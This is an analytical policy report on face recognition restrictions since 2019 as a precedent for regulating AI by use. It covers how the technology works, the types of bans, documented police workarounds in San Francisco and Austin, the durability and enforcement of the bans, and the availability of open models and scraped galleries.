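# Face recognition restrictions as a precedent for regulating AI by use

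## What has been restricted, and what does regulating a use mean?

Face recognition is software that compares faces in images to confirm or discover who someone is. Police use it to identify suspects, airports to check travellers against their passports, shops to spot people they have barred, and phone owners to unlock their phones. Since 2019, cities, states, national governments and companies have banned, paused or set conditions on some of these uses. Few have tried to restrict the software itself, which has continued to spread. These restrictions are therefore one of the longer trials of regulating AI by use, in which lawmakers forbid certain uses of a technology but leave the technology alone. Governments now have to decide whether that approach suits much more general AI systems, and the record on face recognition is one of their few sources of evidence.

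### How the software works

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, divides face recognition into three operations. The system first detects whether an image contains a face. It then extracts the face's features and turns them into a list of numbers, called a template. Finally, it compares the template with one or more stored templates and produces a similarity score. In modern systems, a neural network makes the template. Its developers train it to produce lists that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. The score measures that closeness, often as the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors.

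The system reports a match only when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives, where the system matches two different people, but more false negatives, where it misses a true match. Error rates at a given threshold also differ between groups. In December 2019, the US standards agency NIST found that false positives in one-to-one matching were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for Caucasian ones, depending on the algorithm (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). A system can also fail to detect a face before it compares any faces. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 government-sponsored study in which some systems with older face detectors found the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects but only about 76% of darker-skinned ones in certain scenarios.

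Much of the law depends on the difference between verification and identification. Verification checks one face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification searches for one face in a stored set of named faces, called the gallery. Because identification makes many comparisons, it has more chances to produce a false match. Suppose the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *p*, and the gallery holds *N* people, none of them the person in the photo. The search will produce *pN* false matches on average, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, a phone would unlock for a stranger about once in a million tries. A search of a million driver's licence photos at the same setting would produce at least one false match about 63% of the time.

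The output also varies by use. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the trade body for security suppliers, treats investigation as a separate function. Verification produces an automatic yes or no, while an investigative search gives a detective the highest-scoring images to review. A system that always returns its best candidates will return some even when the person sought is not in the gallery.

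### The parts a rule can attach to

A working face recognition system has five parts: the model that makes the templates, the gallery, the camera or photo that supplies the unknown face, the operator who runs the search, and the decision that follows from it. Lawmakers and courts have regulated each of these parts.

Virginia regulates the model by limiting police to tools that NIST rates at 98% accuracy or better across races and genders, according to Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*. Utah's bill concerned the gallery, in this case the state's driver's licence photos. Legislators considered making federal immigration agencies get a warrant before searching the photos, then amended the bill to ban face recognition for civil immigration enforcement outright, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Facial Recognition in the Public Sector*. Oregon and New Hampshire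 regulate the camera by forbidding police to combine face recognition with body cameras. The source of the picture can affect accuracy. Governing cites an algorithm whose false positive rate reached 7.1% on photos of surveillance-camera quality, well above its rate on mugshots. A test score earned on good photographs, such as the one Virginia relies on, may be a poor guide to accuracy on bad ones.

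Rules on the operator and the decision are mostly about arrests. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counts seven states where a match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest. He thinks this rule is too weak, because a match can still be nearly all of the evidence or influence everything the police do afterwards. In one documented incident, a New York officer asked a witness to confirm a single photo the software had returned. A 2024 settlement in Detroit goes further. It requires officers to be trained before they use the software and to find other evidence before they put a matched person in a photo lineup, and it bars them from telling the witness that there was a match.

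A downloaded face recognition model cannot name anyone until someone supplies a gallery of named faces, and this gallery deserves more attention than it usually gets in debates about AI. Many of the best galleries, including driver's licence databases, belong to agencies that a legislature can command. The obvious way around this is to scrape photographs from the internet, but the European Union has banned untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases.

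### Six kinds of restriction

A ban prohibits a use with no end date, while a moratorium prohibits it for a limited time or until a condition is met. The measures since 2019 fall into six rough kinds.

The best known restrictions are bans on government use. San Francisco passed the first in 2019, covering its own departments, including the police. The German Marshall Fund points out that city staff could still receive face recognition results inadvertently, the sheriff and district attorney could ask for exemptions, and agencies could have another jurisdiction run the search. This last gap is relevant to the city's later compliance record. Boston tried to close it in its 2020 ban by also forbidding officials to obtain results through a third party.

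Bans on private use in public places are rarer. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, became the first US city to adopt one. In Erie County, New York, the *Biometrics Transparency and Privacy Act* (2026) bars commercial establishments from collecting, storing, using or selling customers' biometric information, meaning body measurements that can identify a person.

Consent laws allow a use if the person agrees to it. Colorado's July 2025 rules require consent before anyone applies face or voice recognition and ban the sale of the data, according to WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*. Illinois has an older consent law that has been litigated more.

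The European Union's AI Act is the main example of a prohibition with exceptions. It forbids police to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, except in cases such as an imminent terrorist threat or a missing child. Police who rely on an exception need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, unless it is an emergency. While the Act was still a draft, Europe's data protection watchdogs objected that the exceptions were wide enough to permit mass surveillance anyway.

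Companies have also restricted themselves: IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all committed to pauses in 2020, though these were voluntary and the companies could reverse them. That September, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, interpreted the pauses as an attempt to soften or postpone demands for prohibition. It noted that large vendors were lobbying against bans while publicly asking for regulation.

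The last kind of restriction is licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Full licensing of face recognition is still only a proposal, and the most developed version is a 2020 plan for a federal office to approve products by intended use. Partial versions are in force. In Somerville, Massachusetts, police who want a surveillance tool must explain it in writing to the city council, which holds public meetings and then votes. Montana and Utah require a warrant for most police face recognition searches. A warrant is also a kind of permit, but it approves a single search rather than a product.

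### From San Francisco to 2026

Oregon's body camera rule dates from 2017, but the run of bans began in San Francisco in May 2019. Somerville and Oakland followed within months, and Chatham House counts another dozen US cities by October 2020. The movement then slowed. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that roughly 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020, five more did so in 2021, and none did in 2022 or the first half of 2023. During that year and a half, California, Virginia and New Orleans let prohibitions lapse or replaced them with looser rules.

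States instead set conditions on use. Montana passed the first warrant requirement in 2023. In 2024, Utah added its own, and Maryland limited police searches to a list of serious crimes. The EU's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025.

In the United States, the newest efforts to restrict face recognition target shops and federal agencies. Erie County's executive signed the county's biometrics privacy law on 26 May 2026 (WRVO, *Poloncarz signs Erie County's biometrics privacy law into effect*, 2026). By August, a majority of the New York City Council was sponsoring a bill against scanning customers' faces, though the Speaker had not endorsed it (Lane, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, 2026). In mid-November the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, was still calling on the Council to act. At the federal level, Rep.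 Pramila Jayapal's office announced a bill on 5 February 2026 to stop the two main immigration agencies from using face recognition (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). On 25 September, members of Congress reintroduced a moratorium on federal use, which would also withhold grants from states and cities without matching bans. Meanwhile, federal use has expanded. Since December 2025 a federal rule has extended face recognition to all noncitizens who enter or leave the country, and immigration officers reportedly carry a phone app that searches a stranger's face against government records.

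The number of US jurisdictions with such laws depends on what one counts. The Security Industry Association counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically about face recognition as of December 2025. The association sells to an industry that wants fewer of these laws, but its members need an accurate list to avoid being taken to court. Its count is the most current of the broad ones, though it predates the Erie County law. Laperruque counts 15 states that limited police use by the end of 2024, in part because he includes New Jersey, where the limit comes from a court ruling. WBHM's figure of 23 states instead covers laws against the mass scraping of biometric data.

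### Uses, models and companies

Most of these measures are use-based regulation, meaning that whether a rule applies depends on what a system is for, who runs it and where. San Francisco's ban is a clear example, because the same police software was legal in the next county and the same algorithm was legal on a San Franciscan's phone. Lawmakers have also applied this approach beyond face recognition. On 12 November 2026 the New York City Council voted to ban surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each shopper's price, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The ban covers any retailer that sets prices this way, whether its software is a frontier model or a spreadsheet.

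Model-based regulation sets rules according to the properties of an AI model. Virginia's 98% accuracy rule is the nearest example in face recognition, though it is a hybrid because it applies only to police use. For AI in general, the clearest case is the EU AI Act's extra duties for certain general-purpose models. A model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

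Company-based regulation, also called entity-based regulation, applies to developers according to traits such as their revenue or research spending. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, combines model-based and company-based tests by reserving its heaviest duties for companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Face recognition offers no good example of company-based regulation. The closest is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology after its system repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters. The order binds one firm across its business, but Rite Aid used the technology rather than developing it, and the FTC acted because of the firm's past conduct.

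Lawmakers who regulate a use do not have to define AI. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that they should not try, because existing definitions are vague and include many systems that need no regulation. He proposes that rules instead name the sources of risk, whether technical approaches, capabilities, or applications such as face recognition. But an application needs a definition too, and bills before Congress define face recognition differently. One includes software that infers emotion, while another covers only systems that identify people and verify their identity. The Congressional Research Service warns that a broad definition in a ban could cover people unlocking their phones, and that a narrow one could miss future technologies.

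### What an argument from precedent needs

Someone who argues from precedent infers that, because restricting uses of face recognition had certain results, restricting uses of some other AI capability would have similar results. This follows only if the two cases share whatever produced the results.

Points of control are the people, firms or components on which a government can enforce a rule. A city council that bans police face recognition gives orders to its own employees, whose purchases and case files it can inspect. A ban on something private individuals do at home with an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) has no such point of control, so the success of a police ban would be poor evidence about whether a ban on home use would work.

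The harms have to be comparable as well. Face recognition can cause harm both when it makes mistakes and when it works correctly. Robert Williams, whose lawsuit produced the Detroit settlement, is the first person known to have spent time in jail because of a false match. Madison Square Garden used accurate matches to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. In both cases the harm falls on particular people, who can often find out and sue, and lawmakers can tighten a rule after the first cases. If the main fear about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is that it will help someone with a biological weapon, lawmakers cannot count on being able to tighten the rules after the first case.

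Police departments and retail chains have addresses, budgets, lawyers and reputations. Unlike fraudsters and hostile states, they mostly want to stay within the law, even when they test its limits.

Even where these conditions hold, the value of the precedent depends on its results, and three of them matter most for AI policy. The first is whether those bound by a use rule stop the use when they can easily download the software, or just ask a neighbouring agency to run the search. The second is whether vendors that sell everywhere respond to one strict city by changing the product worldwide, switching the feature off there, or ignoring the city. The third is whether permits are workable, which depends on finding an authority able to judge the applications. New Orleans considered requiring a judge's approval before its police could run a face recognition search, but the judges declined the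 job because, they said, they did not understand the technology well enough.

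## Have the bans stopped the uses they prohibit, and have they lasted?

Police in San Francisco and Austin have broken their cities' bans by asking other agencies to run face recognition searches for them. There are only about 25 known cases across the two cities, even counting those that a plaintiff alleges but no court has confirmed, while police in New York, which has no such ban, ran thousands of searches a year. The count may be too low, because hardly anyone checks whether police obey a ban. Most of the bans seem to still be in force, though Virginia and New Orleans repealed theirs and Baltimore's lapsed.

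### San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's ordinance, which took effect on 15 July 2019, forbids the police to run face recognition software or use results from another agency. In February 2023 the San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, that two police officers had nevertheless requested searches four times. In May 2020 the first officer sent photos of a robbery suspect to a fusion centre, an office where police agencies pool intelligence. Eight days later the officer sent it photos from two more crimes. In June 2021 the second officer, who was investigating a stabbing, asked the fusion centre for a search and then asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A colleague recognised the stabbing suspect after the second officer circulated ordinary alerts.

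The department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, fourteen months after the law took effect, so the first officer may not have known the rule. That excuse does not apply to the stabbing case, because five months earlier every member of the department had been told in a bulletin that obtaining results from outside agencies was unlawful.

MacMillan (2024) reviewed police documents for the Washington Post and brought these requests to national attention. He counted five searches, probably because one of the four requests covered two crimes. A police spokesman told him that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. The department faced no consequences from the city, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined the officers.

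Two months later Secure Justice, a nonprofit that campaigns for oversight of police surveillance, sued the city. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* counted six breaches that the police had admitted by then. Secure Justice alleges that emails it obtained show at least six more officers making at least seven more requests, some under the subject line "Facial Recognition", according to a San Francisco Standard report summarised in *Speed Read*, a digest from the biometrics trade association IBIA. It also accuses the department of withholding 42 policies that the ordinance requires for its other surveillance tools. The group wants a court order against further use of face recognition and an audit of the previous five years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). Its director, Brian Hofer,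 told 48 Hills (2026) in July 2026 that the case was still being fought, and no court has ruled on whether the further requests broke the law.

Austin's record is worse. Its city council passed a resolution in June 2020 that, like San Francisco's ordinance, covers information obtained from face recognition as well as the software itself. The city manager can approve exceptions in an emergency. MacMillan found that Austin officers had since received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Austin officers explicitly asked for six of the searches, between May 2022 and January 2024, and there is no clear request on record for the other seven. Some of these searches seem to have worked, unlike San Francisco's. "That's him! Thank you very much," one Austin officer replied to a set of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated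 assault.

Most of the results came from one Leander officer, whose name Austin detectives passed around. He had an account with Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos scraped from the internet. Clearview forbids customers to share accounts with other agencies, and in 2023 it told customers it would restrict the export of results. The officer pasted the images into emails instead. An Austin police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor city officials had authorised the searches, and promised a review.

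Officers in both cities got around the ban by using another agency's access to a photo gallery. They needed only to send an email and didn't have to acquire face recognition software themselves.

### How many searches did the bans prevent?

New York is the obvious comparison because its police use face recognition heavily and some of their figures are available. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, obtained records showing more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019. The table converts each city's total into a yearly rate per 1,000 officers, assuming roughly 2,000 officers in San Francisco, 1,600 in Austin and 36,000 in New York. It spreads New York's searches over four full years, which if anything understates the rate there.

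| Police force | Period | Recorded searches | Searches per year | Per 1,000 officers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, counted by MacMillan | July 2019 to February 2023 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| San Francisco, including those alleged | July 2019 to July 2024 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Austin | June 2020 to January 2024 | 13 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| New York | 2016 to 2019 | 22,000 | 5,500 | about 150 |

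On these figures, New York officers searched more than 60 times as often as Austin's, and more than 100 times as often as San Francisco's even if every allegation in the lawsuit is true.

The records are certainly incomplete, but the gap is too wide for missing records alone to explain it. At New York's rate, San Francisco officers would have made about 1,100 searches by February 2023, and the five known searches would be less than half a percent of them. It is hard to believe that the department concealed that many searches while several groups were seeking its records.

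It is much less clear that the ban caused the gap. San Francisco's police ran a trial of face recognition between 2013 and 2017, and TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* reported that they were not using it when the supervisors voted. The ban therefore prevented adoption more than it ended a use. Preventing adoption may well be easier, since police don't have to give up existing tools or habits. New York also has a dedicated unit that runs searches on request, so requests there are routine and recorded. A fairer comparison for San Francisco would be a mid-sized city with no ban and no such unit, whose rate would presumably fall between the two.

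The San Francisco count also leaves out two agencies. The district attorney and the sheriff are county officers under California law, and they can exempt themselves from the ordinance by certifying in a letter that it would obstruct their investigations. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the city's financial watchdog, the Controller's Office, found that the district attorney had exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22. It gives face recognition software as an example of an exempted technology for both offices. The auditors did not report how often either office uses it.

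### Three ways around a ban

The searches in Daly City and Leander used the simplest workaround, asking a neighbouring agency to run the search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had advised cities to ban the use of outside results for this reason, and lawmakers in both San Francisco and Austin anticipated the problem and did so. Better drafting would not have prevented these violations, because the requests were already illegal.

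A harder case is a face recognition result that police receive without asking for it. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney until 2022, told MacMillan that he saw evidence that police circulated "be on the lookout" fliers to other agencies, which could run the photos through their own software and send back a name. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the fusion centre's director, Mike Sena, confirmed that his analysts pass on a lead whenever they find a match, and said they would not withhold a murder suspect's name because of another agency's policy. In 2020 the centre supplied a lead on a man whom San Francisco prosecutors charged with illegally firing a gun. The police said they had not requested the search and had identified him by other means.

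Circulating a suspect's photo is ordinary police work that a city could hardly forbid, and any agency with face recognition software can then search the photo. When the FBI published photos of people who had stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, Miami's police assigned two detectives to run them through Clearview, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021). Before Pittsburgh's council passed its 2020 ban, one member, Ricky Burgess, said that the city was already using face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and called the bill "window dressing". Pittsburgh's police say they do not use the technology.

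Police can also get around a ban by using private camera networks. San Francisco's ordinance lets companies and residents use face recognition cameras and share the recordings with investigators, as Fortune (2019) noted when it passed. The first big lawsuit under the ordinance was about private cameras, although not about face recognition. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco*, protesters alleged in 2020 that after the killing of George Floyd, the police had watched them live through cameras run by a business association in the Union Square shopping district. The protesters lost the case and their appeal.

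In New Orleans a private network also did face recognition. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by a former police officer, runs cameras on homes and businesses across the city. A second Washington Post investigation, published in May 2025, found that since early 2023 Project NOLA's software had compared passers-by with a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones. The founder built the list partly from police mugshots. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, by the group's count. The city had already replaced its ban with rules that let police request searches for particular suspects in violent crimes and required them to report each search to the council. Live scanning of everyone who walked past a camera was a very different use, and the department's reports to the council did not mention it.

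The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they were legal. The network kept running because the city's rules bind only its police. In May 2025, after ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail, Project NOLA spotted two of them with its cameras and passed the sightings to the state police. That summer, council members were considering an ordinance to allow live alerts.

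Federal use of face recognition is the third way around the bans, and the one cities can do least about. A city cannot give orders to federal officers, and San Francisco's ban never applied to the federal government's use of face recognition at airports and ports, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported at the time. This mattered less when federal agencies mostly used the technology to check passports. Since 2025, immigration officers have also used their phone app, Mobile Fortify, on people in the street. Minneapolis banned its own police from using face recognition in February 2021. During the large federal immigration operation there in the winter of 2025–26, the New York Times reported, agents used the technology on people in the city, including protesters. The police ban was still in force but did not protect them. Only Congress or the federal courts could have protected them, and the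 bill that members of Congress announced in February 2026 was an attempt to do so.

A city can act against two of the three routes. It can discipline an officer who emails a neighbouring force, though San Francisco apparently did little of this, and it can forbid its police to accept alerts from a private network. It has no authority over federal agents, however well it writes or enforces its law.

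### Which bans have lasted?

Baltimore's ban expired because the city council had set an end date and did not extend it. The 2021 ordinance prohibited private businesses and most city agencies from using face recognition until 31 December 2022, with criminal penalties for violations. It did not cover the police department, which was then under state control, so it is misleading to count it as a failed police ban, as is often done.

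A California law that prohibited police from using live face recognition with body cameras similarly expired on 1 January 2023. The following month, legislators introduced *AB 642* (2023), which proposed requirements for police agencies that use the technology.

Virginia reversed its ban faster than any other jurisdiction. From July 2021, local police could not use face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. Police groups objected, and within a year the legislature passed a general authorisation, which took effect in July 2022. The new law permits searches for a list of purposes and forbids live tracking in public. It also contains the 98% accuracy rule described earlier, so the ban in effect became a moratorium that ended when the software met a test score.

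New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and repealed the ban in July 2022, after homicides rose sharply and the mayor and the police asked for the technology back. The searches allowed by the repeal seem to have achieved little. Politico examined the police department's reports on its first year of searches in 2023 and found that most searches had failed to identify anyone and that nearly all the people searched for were Black. Over the same period, Project NOLA's alerts led to arrests outside the rules that the council had just written.

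San Francisco has kept its ban but weakened the law around it. Proposition E, a ballot measure backed by then-mayor London Breed, passed in March 2024. It lets police try a new surveillance technology for a year before they propose a policy for it, and keep using it until the supervisors decide. It also exempts drones in vehicle pursuits, and the Controller's Office says this exemption may include face recognition on the drone's video. The supervisors had already loosened the ban itself in December 2019 by allowing departments to have equipment with built-in face recognition, such as phones that unlock by face, as long as nobody uses the feature on the public, a condition the city relies on its police to follow.

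The other bans have mostly survived, at least on paper. In May 2024, MacMillan reported that 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use, citing the Security Industry Association's list. Biometric Update had counted about 23 bans by the end of 2021, so there was probably no mass repeal. However, the two lists may define a ban differently, and some places may have repealed their bans since voting for them.

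The bans that ended did so because they expired, police lobbied against them or violent crime rose. Evidence that officers were evading them seems to have played no part. MacMillan's findings came out two years after the Virginia and New Orleans repeals, and New Orleans police had already got their ban lifted by asking openly. Crimes by police can also build support for a ban. Austin passed its resolution a month after George Floyd's murder, as part of a package that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. A policy director at a local civil rights group told MacMillan that the outcry had suddenly made possible reforms the community had been discussing for years. Laws passed at such times may be vulnerable when the public's fears change, and New Orleans fits that pattern. But most of the 2020 bans outlasted the rise in crime that followed.

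### What do bans cost investigations?

Police argue that face recognition gives detectives a name when they have only a picture. New York's police department reported that in 2019 it received 9,850 requests for searches and found 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murders and 66 rapes. If even a small share of those cases would otherwise have gone unsolved, a ban would also harm people. San Francisco's police union opposed the city's ban before the 2019 vote by having supporters send the supervisors a form letter, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*.

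The New York figures, however, count possible matches, not solved crimes, and they leave out what detectives would have done without the software. In San Francisco's stabbing case, a colleague with a good memory succeeded where two searches had failed. But San Francisco's failures do not prove that the tool is useless. If each search has the 25% chance of a possible match that New York's figures imply, five independent searches would all fail about 23% of the time.

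The best known attempt to measure the effect of police face recognition on crime is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024). They studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a city's crime rate after its police adopt face recognition with the change over the same years in cities that have not adopted it. This controls for fixed differences between the cities and for trends that affect them all. The researchers found that adoption was followed by lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

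This is evidence for the police side, and critics who say that nobody has shown a benefit should address it. But it does not show what a city loses by banning the tool. The estimate is valid only if crime in the adopting cities would otherwise have followed the same path as in the other cities. A police department that buys face recognition may also be buying cameras, opening a crime analysis centre or hiring detectives, and if these changes came at the same time, the estimate would include their effects too. The date of adoption is also a crude measure of use, since one department may run thousands of searches a year and another a handful. Finally, the study estimates the effect of police adopting the tool, which is only roughly the reverse of the effect of a ban in a city that does not have it.

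An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson and colleagues, 2022), compared 1,136 cities and found wider gaps between Black and white arrest rates where police used face recognition. That comparison is weaker than the later one because cities that buy the software may differ in many other ways from those that do not. The two results also do not directly contradict each other, since the later finding on disparities covers only arrests for violent offences.

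Critics of police use reply that the searches have sent innocent people to jail. MacMillan counted at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States by May 2024, and six of the seven people were Black. Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 after police wrongly arrested him for shoplifting watches (Associated Press, 2024). Williams welcomed the new safeguards that came with the settlement but said he would rather the police did not use the technology at all. A false match can also damage the investigation by leading detectives to stop looking for the person who committed the crime.

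The count of seven wrongful arrests includes only people who discovered what had happened and sued. It is small compared with the thousands of searches run each year in one city alone, and defenders of the technology can fairly point out that eyewitnesses make mistakes too. But nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrests per search, because investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports. They treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, so prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. The same secrecy weakens the police's argument for the technology, since departments that do not record when a search led to an arrest cannot show how many crimes the searches solved.

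### Who makes the police obey?

San Francisco's ordinance relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. Under the clause quoted in 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), a person must first notify the city of a violation. If the department does not correct it within 30 days, the person can sue, and a winner recovers legal fees. This procedure suits a continuing failure, such as a missing policy, which the department can correct by writing one. It is less suited to a face recognition search, which takes seconds and cannot be undone. The city could presumably argue that retraining the officer corrects a past search, and plaintiffs could argue that the department must end the practice.

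EFF argues that the right to sue is indispensable because officials rarely have the resources to police other officials and often do not want to report their peers, while residents cannot afford to sue without the prospect of recovering legal fees. In September 2025 Matt Dorsey, a San Francisco supervisor who used to work in the police department's press office, introduced a bill to abolish the fees. He argued that they encourage baseless suits over a law that is "absurdly detailed and onerous", according to The Voice of San Francisco. He also objects that Hofer, who helped write the ordinance, now runs a group that could collect money under it.

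Dorsey's complaint about the complexity of the law has some support. The Controller's Office found that the city puts a device that anonymously counts park visitors through the same approval process as a drone with face recognition. But his remedy would leave enforcement mostly to the district attorney, who works with the police every day, and the city attorney, who defends them in court. There is also little sign so far of a flood of litigation, since the protesters lost their case and the Secure Justice case is unfinished. Dorsey's bill was still pending in July 2026, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF*.

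Courts can also discourage illegal searches by excluding what police learn from them. Maine's 2021 statute restricting face recognition makes unlawfully obtained results inadmissible. But prosecutors almost never offer a match as evidence. They offer the witness who later picked the suspect from a line-up, or the stolen goods found in the suspect's home. Exclusion therefore matters only if it also covers this later evidence and the defence knows that a search took place. A New Jersey appeals court addressed the second problem in 2023, when it ruled that prosecutors must give a defendant details of the face recognition search that had led police to him. Prosecutors can also choose not to use illegally obtained evidence. Boudin told MacMillan that as district attorney he was wary of bringing cases that might rest on information obtained in violation of the ban. A newly elected district attorney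 could drop that policy.

Mandatory reporting has produced the only official account of violations in San Francisco, though it sounds weaker than either of these. The reporting was slow, and the supervisors did not learn of a May 2020 request until February 2023. The San Francisco Police Department's own list of its surveillance reports, which runs to 2024, shows a face recognition addendum for 2022 and none for any other year. The requests may have stopped, or the department may have stopped reporting them, and outsiders cannot tell which. In New Orleans, the council received regular reports on face recognition that omitted its most important use.

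Self-reporting fails in this way when nobody verifies the reports. The Controller's Office found that no San Francisco agency or other body is responsible for monitoring whether departments comply with the ordinance. If a department does not disclose a complaint against itself, neither the supervisors nor the public will hear of it. San Francisco has one full-time employee administering the law, while San Jose, a larger city nearby, has four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team.

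Outsiders have instead done most of the checking, by requesting public records. Secure Justice obtained the San Francisco emails this way, and the Washington Post obtained many of the Austin ones. The method works only if the police comply. When EFF asked San Francisco's police for documents about face recognition and their dealings with the fusion centre, the department responded so inadequately that the city's public records appeals body unanimously found it had violated state and local law.

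San Francisco's supervisors have been moving towards less oversight. The San Francisco Administrative Code now requires departments to file a surveillance report only every two years after their first. In July 2026 the supervisors were due to consider a 350-page bill that would reduce the Controller's compliance audits from once a year to once every five years. Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write the ordinance, objected that within five years the city could lawfully erase the relevant data and the deadlines for lawsuits could pass.

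San Jose's privacy office has checked more directly whether police were following their own rules on licence plate readers, by reading the system's access logs, which record who searched for what. A similar audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper searches of San Francisco's licence plate database in the previous year, many times the number of face recognition searches that anyone has documented there since 2019. But when another agency runs a face recognition search as a favour, after an emailed request, the search never appears in the city's own logs. The log belongs to the agency that ran the search, such as Leander, Daly City or the fusion centre, and the city that passed the ban has no power to inspect it. A state legislature does have that power over local police, and could require any agency that runs a search for another to record who asked and to notify the city concerned.

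## Can a use be prohibited when the models are freely available?

Free models make a use harder to prohibit, but how much harder depends on what else the user needs and on whether a government can find and punish that user. The officers in San Francisco and Austin who got around their cities' bans could have downloaded face recognition software for free, but they would have had no gallery to search. Governments can easily find shops and police forces, but they usually can't find someone looking up a stranger's name at home, and the law restricts that person mainly through the companies that own galleries.

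### What anyone can download

Capable face recognition models have been free for about a decade. One of the oldest still in wide use comes with dlib, a software library by Davis King. An add-on package, face_recognition, lets a beginner run it in a few lines of code. InsightFace, an open-source project, offers stronger models trained with ArcFace, a method the project's developers published with researchers at Imperial College London in 2018. InsightFace licenses its pretrained models only for non-commercial research, but it has no practical way to see how people use their copies.

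These models cost almost nothing to run. A large ArcFace model takes up roughly 250 megabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. It turns each face into a template of 512 numbers, which takes up about two kilobytes, so the templates of a million people fit in about two gigabytes. A laptop can compare a new face with all of them in about a second.

The accuracy of open models is harder to state, because NIST mostly tests software that companies submit. In 2018 the best submission failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a gallery of 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014, and the leading products now fail in roughly 0.1%. Developers of open models tend to report scores on public benchmarks instead. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, an old and fairly easy set of paired photos, dlib's model is right about 99.4% of the time and ArcFace about 99.8%.

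Those scores make the software look better than it is. If dlib's model wrongly matched 0.6% of strangers, a search of a million faces would return about 6,000 wrong people. ArcFace did much better on a harder benchmark, recognising about 96% of true pairs while wrongly matching one pair of strangers in 10,000. Even at that setting, a shop with a list of 500 barred people would wrongly flag about 5% of its other customers. A strict threshold matters less to a detective or a stalker, who can check the top few results by eye. The free software is therefore good enough for someone who searches a small set of faces or is willing to check the results.

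### Clearview AI's gallery

Clearview AI, the New York company whose account Austin's police borrowed, built its gallery without asking the people in it. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion in a privacy case against the company, describes how the system works. Clearview scrapes photos from public websites, including social media, and turns the faces into templates. A customer who uploads a photo of a stranger gets back other photos of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages often include the person's name and may also reveal their friends, politics or religion.

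Clearview's gallery holds more than 60 billion images from sources that include news sites and the payment app Venmo, according to National Law Review's *First BIPA litigation class members receive equity Clearview AI*. If Clearview's templates were the size of ArcFace's, they would take up about 120 terabytes, which fits on half a dozen large hard drives. A fast search would need more expensive equipment, but copying the company is hard mainly because a competitor would have to collect billions of photos from websites that mostly forbid it, and then sell searches openly enough to find customers, when the people in the photos can find out and sue.

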